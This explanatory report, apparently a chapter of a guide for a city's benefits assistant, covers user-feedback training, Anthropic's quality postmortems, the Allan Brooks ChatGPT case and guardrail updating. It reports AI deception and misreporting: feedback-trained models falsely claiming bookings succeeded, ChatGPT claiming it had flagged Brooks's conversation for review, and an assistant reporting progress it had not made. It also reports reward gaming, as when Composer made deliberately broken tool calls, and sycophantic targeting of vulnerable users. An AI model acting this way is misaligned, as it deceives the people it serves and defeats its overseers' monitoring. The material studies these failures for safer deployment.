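*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained small models to maximise ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. A city would create the same incentive if it used residents' ratings to train an assistant that submits applications for them.

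In a setting modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage things like drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An operator who looked only at averages could easily miss this behaviour.

The researchers also tried using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

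The researchers chose settings where they expected harm, and their experiments involved no real users. Their results show that this kind of training can produce deception, but not how often it would do so in a real product.

Developers often train on a preference model, which predicts what people prefer, instead of directly on users' ratings. This may remove some of the bias. With Claude's help, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each and selected the one scored highest by a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model neither discouraged these answers nor favoured them, although users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest it would favour them.

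#### Learning from what users complained about

A complaint is more informative than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was missing. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from such complaints. They collected conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the original question, with the complaint provided in one condition and withheld in another. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also wrote new answers to randomly chosen questions. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples of each kind.

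The table shows the results for training on WildChat, as measured by two tests. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, with an average length of about 92 tokens, while WildBench has more complex questions from real users, with an average length of 499 tokens. The two tests use different scales, and higher is better on both.

| New answers used for training | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, long questions | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, long questions |
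|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| To questions with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| To questions with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped both models on short questions and hurt both on long ones. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on short questions and again hurt both models on long ones.

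Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at what users hadn't said. Guessing can help when a question is short and vague, but when a question is long and has clear instructions, the model needs to follow them closely. Suppose a resident asks for the income limit for food assistance, gets the limit for one person, and then writes that she meant a family of four. A model trained to answer her first question with the limit for four may learn to assume a family of four when nobody has mentioned one.

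In a separate comparison that fits this explanation, another model chose between the answers written with and without the complaint. It chose the answer that used the complaint in 44% of the WildChat cases when given the complaint, but in only 9% when given just the original question.

Noise in the data may also have contributed. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints, and in a test on full conversations, only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback actually were. The researchers also trained models simply to imitate answers that users had praised and avoid those that users had complained about. The results were mixed, and Vicuna got worse on long questions.

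#### A more favourable case

User feedback has worked better for Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests code while a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a developer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

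0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the chance that the developer accepts it is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when it is less confident than that. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if the number of opportunities stayed the same, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

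This reward has two advantages over hearts. It covers almost every suggestion the model shows, instead of one answer in a thousand, and developers can often see immediately whether the code is what they wanted.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in A/B tests, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, but runs each one through offline evaluations first.

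Composer still learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

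Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and it is more plausible for code that a developer can run than for an answer about eligibility that a resident can't check. The city's closest equivalent to code that stays in use is an approved application, but approval comes weeks later and only for residents who applied.

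## Incident reports: declines and warnings that monitoring missed

Users may notice that an assistant has got worse weeks before its operator can explain why. This happened to Anthropic twice between August 2025 and April 2026. Both times, three separate faults had overlapped, and the company published a postmortem explaining what went wrong, why it took so long to find and what would change.

### Three server faults in 2025

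Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that run Claude. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

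Some users got many more bad answers than others because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the message before it. Someone whose message went to the wrong kind of server could get a series of bad answers, while most people noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's chips. The model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

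New code for choosing the next token exposed an older bug when it went live on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A December 2024 workaround for a related problem had happened to prevent this, but engineers removed it because they thought the new code had made it unnecessary. The bug was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

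Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the new complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

### Three product changes in 2026

In the second episode, the faults were in the Claude Code application, not in the model or its servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes.

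On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

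On March 26, Anthropic tried to make old sessions quicker to resume. If a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

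| Cause | Start | Fix | Share affected | Signals that stayed silent | Signal that led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sept 4; on Anthropic's own platforms by Sept 16 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Evaluations | User reports |
| Misconfigured servers producing stray characters | Aug 25, 2025 | Sept 2 | Not published | Evaluations, deployment tests | User reports |
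| Bug in choosing the next token | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | Sept 4 for Haiku 3.5, Sept 12 for Opus 3 | Not published | Evaluations | The investigation, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7 | Users who kept the default, as most did | Evaluations, which showed only a slight decline | User reports |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | Code reviews, automated tests, use by staff | User reports |
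| Limit on answer length | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20 | Not published | Weeks of evaluations | A broader evaluation, run because of user reports |

Two of the 2026 changes would have looked like improvements in the technical metrics, since lower effort shortened response times and shorter answers used fewer tokens. The deletion bug should have been easier to see. When it deleted text from a conversation, the servers could no longer reuse the cached version, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cached tokens might have revealed the bug, but probably only if it showed resumed sessions separately.

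### Why detection was slow

The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms for different users at different times, so together they looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, because such changes are routine. An operator can make such connections easier to see by putting complaints and all changes on one timeline, including changes that nobody expects to affect answers. Traces would have helped only if they recorded which group of servers had answered.

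The evaluations were also poorly suited to catching the faults. Anthropic didn't run them continuously on the servers that customers used, and now plans to. Even if it had, they could easily have missed the early routing error. If each of 100 test prompts had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, there would be a 45% chance that none of them did. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still get full marks on the test.

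Anthropic acknowledges that in 2025 it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A drop as small as the one in 2026 is hard to detect with such evaluations. If an assistant's true score fell from 80% to 77%, a standard statistical test using a separate set of 500 questions for each version would detect the drop only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,900 questions per version. Giving both versions the same questions would reduce that number, because some questions are hard for both.

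Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but in 2026 many had a different build, meant for testing new features. An internal experiment on the servers made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly what customers use. The city could make the same mistake if caseworkers tested its benefits assistant on an internal page with a newer system prompt than the public version.

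Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation too. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce. A complaint therefore drew attention to a problem and also gave engineers an example they could read. The city could get the same benefit by asking residents who click the thumbs-down whether staff may read the conversation.

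### How many responses it takes to notice a small fault

Anthropic hasn't published its thumbs-down rates, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of normal responses and 2% of faulty ones. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate is

0.992 × 0.5% + 0.008 × 2% = 0.512%

To find out whether the rate has really risen, the operator compares two periods of equal size. The number of responses needed in each is approximately

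n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two thumbs-down rates. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a significance level of 5%, so the test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size.

| Comparison | Thumbs-down rates | Responses needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
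| Before and during a fault affecting 0.8% of requests | 0.5% and 0.512% | about 5.5 million |
| Before and during a fault affecting 16% of requests | 0.5% and 0.74% | about 17,000 |
| Healthy and faulty servers at the same time | 0.5% and 2% | about 860 |

These numbers include every response, rated or not. The first is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Averaging over all requests makes that difference 125 times smaller than it is between healthy and faulty servers.

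The operator would have to wait for 860 responses from the faulty servers. Since those servers handle 0.8% of traffic, this would take about 107,500 responses in total, roughly a hundredth of the 11 million needed to compare two periods.

The formula assumes that the normal rate is the same in both periods. If a new group of stricter users raised it from 0.50% to 0.52%, that would be a bigger change than the fault caused, and collecting more responses wouldn't separate the two. Comparing two groups of servers over the same period largely avoids this problem if both receive similar requests.

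The formula also assumes that responses are independent, which they weren't at Anthropic. One annoyed user on a bad server might click the thumbs-down ten times, so the operator would need more responses or would have to count users instead. The figure of 860 is also rough, because a healthy group of that size would produce only about four thumbs-down.

An operator doesn't know in advance which servers are faulty, so it has to test them all. If it tests each of 100 groups of servers against the rest at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms even when every server works. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of responses needed in each group from 860 to about 2,000. That is still manageable for a large company.

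At 1,000 questions a month, the city would need more than 450 years to collect 5.5 million responses. It also can't compare servers, because it doesn't know which one produced each answer. It would have to rely on its provider and on its nightly test questions, which could detect a large decline but not a fault this rare.

### What postmortems leave out

Users helped to reveal almost all of the faults in the table, but this doesn't mean that monitoring usually fails. Operators choose which incidents to write about, and they rarely publish a postmortem for a fault that an alarm catches within minutes. If alarms caught 95 of 100 faults and users found the other five, the published reports might cover only those five. Anthropic notes that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail.

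Outside evidence can fill some of the gaps. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, before Anthropic published its explanation. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had told users that the lower effort setting was a response to feedback and that a pop-up had announced it. Many users thought the company hadn't made the change clear.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had meanwhile published her own analysis, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but had begun to edit sooner, make more mistakes and need more help. An operator could track the ratio of files read to files edited without collecting ratings or reading conversations.

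InfoQ considers Laurenzo's findings a close match for the three causes in the postmortem, but the dates fit less well. Nolan places the shift in behaviour between late February and early March. The deletion bug began only on March 26, and the lower effort setting, introduced on March 4, could explain at most the end of that period. Cherny replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. Either Laurenzo measured something else, or the postmortem doesn't cover everything that went wrong.

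Users also described problems that the postmortem doesn't mention. Some said Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Another said the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. These are individual reports on Reddit, so they are leads to investigate more than established facts.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

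Complaints eventually led to repairs in Anthropic's two episodes, but Allan Brooks got only generic replies when he complained to OpenAI. Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 in a conversation with ChatGPT of more than a million words. The conversation persuaded him that he had discovered a form of mathematics that could bring down the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Google's Gemini chatbot helped Brooks break free of the delusion.

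Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), when Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so, and later that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

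Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He asked the team to pass his report to its safety or legal staff. The next reply explained that chatbots can make things up and suggested clicking the thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote again with files of excerpts but still had no sign that anyone who could change the product had seen them.

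Operators rarely receive explicit feedback this detailed. A system that counted support messages by topic might still have recorded Brooks's first message as a question about personalisation and marked it as answered.

#### What the classifiers found

Adler also tested whether software could have detected the problem from the conversation. Two months before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published a set of classifiers for emotional content. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the original 25 in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. A language model first checks a whole conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. If it finds one, narrower classifiers check for specific signs, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name, and return yes, no or unsure. Most conversations skipped the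 narrower checks, which made it practical to analyse more than three million.

In a sample of 200 messages from Brooks's conversation, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*).

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier only against a small set of examples. They intended the results to describe patterns across many conversations, not to classify each one precisely. They also warn that long conversations produce more false positives, because one flagged message flags the whole conversation. Adler's percentages count messages, so they avoid that problem. But agreement is also common in harmless conversations. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may get a lot of it. Before using these labels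 as an alarm, an operator would have to measure how often they appear in ordinary use.

#### What the analysis can't show about OpenAI's live systems

Adler ran the classifiers months later, so his results show that they could have flagged the conversation, but not that they did. He told Nolan that OpenAI had capable classifiers whose signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This could mean that staff ignored an alert or that there was no alert. Zeff notes that OpenAI hadn't committed to using the classifiers in practice, and that it was unclear whether the company was running any such checks when Brooks was using ChatGPT. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, adds that OpenAI hadn't since announced that it was using them.

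The best evidence on this point comes from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. So it seems more likely that OpenAI had no live alert about Brooks than that someone dismissed one.

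Other warnings did reach OpenAI. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April, it restored a March version that was itself too sycophantic. The March version was still the default when Brooks had his conversation, so the rollback had removed the version that drew the most complaints but had not ended the sycophancy.

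#### Why a classifier alone would not have been enough

If OpenAI had run such a classifier on every conversation, it would also have needed a way to deal with the results. The company later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million people a week. A classifier that found all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 8.6 million people, and only 6.5% of the flags would be correct.

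No support team could read that many conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to find. An operator has to decide in advance which flags software will handle, for example by switching to a more cautious model, and which a person will read. A person should also read any written report in which a user describes being harmed, since such reports are far rarer than flags and usually explain what happened.

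### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. For an update that October, OpenAI created offline evaluations for emotional reliance and conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

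OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's responses in several areas of mental health now fell short of OpenAI's standards 65% to 80% less often. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company hadn't described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, or committed to updating the figures regularly. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has criticized AI companies more generally for being more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

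Outside tests support the claim that the model itself improved. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* covers a study in which researchers in New York and London played a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a Stanford psychiatrist who had tested GPT-5 praised its advice but found it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation like Brooks's. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

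OpenAI has also changed what it looks for, and by November 2025 it was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes LLM judges that search stored conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant had promised to work in the background and reported progress it hadn't made, much like the false reports to Brooks.

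This method might have found the end of Brooks's conversation, when he was upset, but could well have missed the weeks before, when he was excited about his discovery. It also runs after the fact, so it can help OpenAI correct a model but can't help the user in time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes a short factual note during a conversation when a user shows signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations for a limited time. In difficult test cases where the risk emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so someone with Brooks's delusions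 but no sign of either would not benefit.

Detecting a risk doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches someone who can help. OpenAI had introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate that they plan to harm themselves. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that these alerts had failed.

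## Updating guardrails when new kinds of query appear

A guardrail written before a new type of query appeared can block too much or too little. For example, when residents start asking a city's assistant about a winter heating grant, the topic filter may block harmless questions because nobody has added the grant to the list of permitted subjects. It may also let through questions the assistant shouldn't answer, because they look like ordinary questions about benefits.

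### The update cycle

Updating a guardrail takes nine steps. In the city's case, they would go like this:

1. The city notices the new type. Its clustering finds about 70 conversations about the grant in October.
2. Staff read a sample. Most residents ask who qualifies and how to apply. Some ask whether taking the grant could harm their immigration application, and a few ask how to keep a second income off the form.
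3. Someone who knows the rules decides what the assistant should do. It will answer questions about eligibility, hand immigration questions over to a legal adviser and refuse to help anyone hide income.
4. Two caseworkers label examples with these decisions. They include harmless near misses, such as a resident who asks whether to list income from a job that has ended.
5. Engineers change the guardrail.
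6. They test it on new cases that they didn't use to make the change, and on old cases that the previous version handled correctly.
7. They run the new guardrail in shadow mode.
8. They release it in stages, and go back to the old version if something breaks.
9. Staff keep checking samples of both blocked and allowed conversations, because wrong refusals appear only among the blocked ones and misses only among the allowed ones.

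Software can help with the first step. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a guardrail sold by the security company Sangfor. The system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar examples in the guardrail's training data, and sets aside those that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours. It then clusters these conversations and shows staff any cluster with at least 30 members. Staff decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. The city had only 18 conversations about the grant in the first week, so this system would not have shown them to staff until the second week.

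The two steps before full release can prevent serious mistakes. According to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, shadow runs exposed a configuration that would have blocked too many legitimate messages. But these steps need enough relevant traffic. If the city released a change to 5% of its 1,000 monthly conversations, only three or four of those 50 would concern the grant. It would learn more by running the new guardrail on all of October's stored conversations and reading every case where the decision changes.

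### Four kinds of change

| Change | What staff edit | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt | A correction is urgent | The model may not follow them, and other answers may change |
| Written policy | A list of permitted or forbidden requests, which a classifier reads | The rules change often | Vague wording causes errors in both directions |
| Retrained classifier | Labelled examples | Requests are disguised, or differ only subtly from harmless ones | It needs many examples, and may get worse at old cases |
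| New source material | The documents that retrieval searches | The assistant should answer but lacks the facts | It blocks nothing |

The city needs three of these. It adds the official rules for the grant to its documents, puts immigration questions on the list of requests to hand over, and uses an instruction as a stopgap until both are ready. If the city permits questions about the grant before it adds the rules, the assistant may answer them from pages about other benefits. Retraining a classifier would be too much work for 70 conversations. Airbnb follows a similar sequence when a new attack appears, starting with lists of blocked text patterns, then changing a prompt and finally training a classifier.

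Instructing an LLM can work quite well on its own. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) compared this approach with small classifiers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Both were used to recognise requests outside an assistant's scope, such as asking a health policy assistant for computer code. The classifiers read both the system prompt and the user's message, so they could judge a message against whatever scope the prompt described. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, because an assistant has no real queries before launch. On 17,201 test examples, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o with instructions and 0.91 for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

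GPT-4o also wrote the test examples, but the classifiers did about as well on examples from other models. They did worse on a public collection of harmless requests and attempts to break an assistant's rules, with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.83. GovTech has used the method internally since September 2024, and its teams usually set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of live queries to retrain the classifier. *Fence* (2026) also found that small models trained on artificial examples for one use did better than simple prompts.

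#### Lists of permitted and forbidden requests

A general language model can also act as the classifier, with the policy in its prompt. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Uber in *Persona Guardrail*. They had also tried comparing messages with stored examples, training a dedicated classifier, and combining stored examples with a language model. The dedicated classifier did well on the assistants in its training data but worse on new assistants or when an assistant's permitted tasks changed. Stored examples took a lot of work to keep up to date.

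Researchers tested different policies on 2,000 messages to and from assistants for office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some messages were attacks, and others were harmless but out of scope, such as a request for a poem.

| Policy given to the classifier | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Attacks blocked | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
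| List of permitted requests | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests can cover known attacks but not everything an assistant wasn't built for. A list of permitted requests avoids that problem, but someone has to update it when legitimate new topics appear. The city can stop its assistant from refusing grant questions by adding one line to the permitted list, once someone notices that the topic is missing.

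The researchers wrote the revision after studying errors on the same messages they used to test it, which could have inflated its score. To check, they split the messages into three parts and tested each version on a part that hadn't influenced it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then 96.7%, so most of the gain was real. But many of the attack messages came from templates, so the three parts may be more alike than traffic from one month to the next.

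Strict policies can block permitted requests when people ask two things at once. The classifier blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. A resident who asks in one message whether she qualifies for the grant and whether it could affect her immigration application would probably get no answer to either question. The city would need a third outcome besides allowing and blocking, such as answering the eligibility question and adding the legal adviser's phone number.

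### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a national agency runs a similar benefits assistant that receives 100,000 queries a day. Of these, 200 are about whether a grant could harm an immigration application, and the other 99,800 are harmless. The agency can choose between two guardrail settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
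| Risky queries flagged | 0.9 × 200 = 180 | 0.7 × 200 = 140 |
| Risky queries missed | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless queries flagged | 0.01 × 99,800 = 998 | 0.001 × 99,800 ≈ 100 |
| Precision | 180 / 1,178 ≈ 15% | 140 / 240 ≈ 58% |

The sensitive setting catches 40 more risky queries a day but wrongly flags 898 more harmless ones, about 22 for each extra risky query caught. The better setting depends on what happens to a flagged query. If the assistant answers as usual and adds the legal adviser's number, a wrong flag does almost no harm and the agency should choose the sensitive setting. If the assistant refuses to answer, the sensitive setting wrongly denies 998 people a day an answer. If staff read every flagged query and spend two minutes on each, they need 39 hours a day with the sensitive setting and eight with the cautious one.

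A second, slower check can make the choice easier. Suppose it confirms 95% of the risky queries that the sensitive setting flags and clears 90% of the harmless ones. That leaves 171 risky and 100 harmless queries flagged, so precision rises to 63% while recall falls only to 86%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both use the same model and prompt.

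Precision can also change while the guardrail stays the same. If news coverage raises the number of immigration questions from 200 to 2,000 a day, the sensitive setting's precision rises from 15% to 65%. When the coverage ends, precision falls again, and staff may think the guardrail has got worse.

### Setting a threshold, and when its guarantee fails

An operator usually moves between such settings by changing a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose one that keeps the false positive rate below a chosen limit. Their monitor gets a safety score from another model at each step of an answer or conversation, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. A higher threshold therefore means more alarms. Calibration has three steps:

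1. People label a set of past conversations as safe or unsafe.
2. For each possible threshold, software counts how many of the safe conversations would have raised an alarm.
3. It picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations, k is the number that would have raised an alarm, and ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate. With 500 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 4, because 5/501 is just under 1% and 6/501 is above it.

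This guarantees that the false positive rate is at most 1% on average over all the sets of conversations the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold with a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter method that limits the chance of this. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the operator would have to choose a threshold at which none of the 500 safe conversations raised an alarm, and that threshold would miss more unsafe conversations.

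The guarantee limits the false positive rate but doesn't ensure precision. The agency's sensitive setting has a false positive rate of exactly 1%, yet 85% of its flags are wrong. The guarantee doesn't limit misses either. An operator can use the same formula to limit them instead by counting unsafe conversations that raised no alarm, but this requires enough unsafe examples. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 10% of unsafe conversations, the operator needs at least nine such examples, which it may not have when a new query type has just appeared.

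In tests on maths solutions and on conversations with harmful requests, this method kept false alarms within the chosen limits. It caught close to 100% of harmful conversations when the score came from a classifier trained for the dataset being tested, but below 80% on a different dataset when the score came from a general-purpose classifier.

The guarantee also assumes that future conversations come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and new query types break this assumption. Suppose the city calibrated its threshold in September for a false positive rate of 1%. The scoring model has no examples of the heating grant and gives 15% of harmless grant conversations a low score. If 7% of October's conversations concern the grant, the overall rate is

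0.93 × 1% + 0.07 × 15% ≈ 2%

which is twice the limit, although nobody changed the threshold or the model. The overall figure also hides how badly the guardrail treats people who ask about the grant.

The city can label recent conversations and recalibrate the guardrail. A separate guarantee of 1% for the grant would need at least 99 harmless conversations about it, and October had only about 70 grant conversations in total. Until it has more, the city could accept a looser limit for grant questions or have staff check the ones the guardrail flags. Schirmer and colleagues also point to statistical tests, some of which need no labels, that continuously check a live system for a rise in errors.

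### How Uber tests and releases a policy

Uber's classifier checks each message before it reaches the assistant and each answer before the user sees it, so the time it takes adds to the user's wait. To save time, it outputs either allow or block as a single token. About 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the server can process that part once and reuse the result.

Pal and colleagues measured how long each check took on one chip as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests per second. The median was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61, both below Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 and crossed the limit at 30 requests per second. These times don't include network delays or the rest of the application.

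Uber also saves time by rejecting any input over 4,096 tokens without checking it, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. If those users get no answer, the limit may affect more people than the classifier's mistakes, which Uber says block less than 1% of legitimate requests in production. On a benefits assistant, the limit might affect residents who paste in a long rejection letter.

For every check, Uber records the decision, the assistant, the policy version, the response time and the outcome. It doesn't routinely record the text, and keeps only a redacted sample for a limited time.

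At Uber, each assistant has its own policy, with lists of permitted and forbidden requests and similar lists for answers. When Uber puts a policy into use, the system saves a fixed copy. Staff never edit that copy but draft and test a new one, so they can always restore exactly what was running before. Because a policy is a configuration file, they can release it without reinstalling the model.

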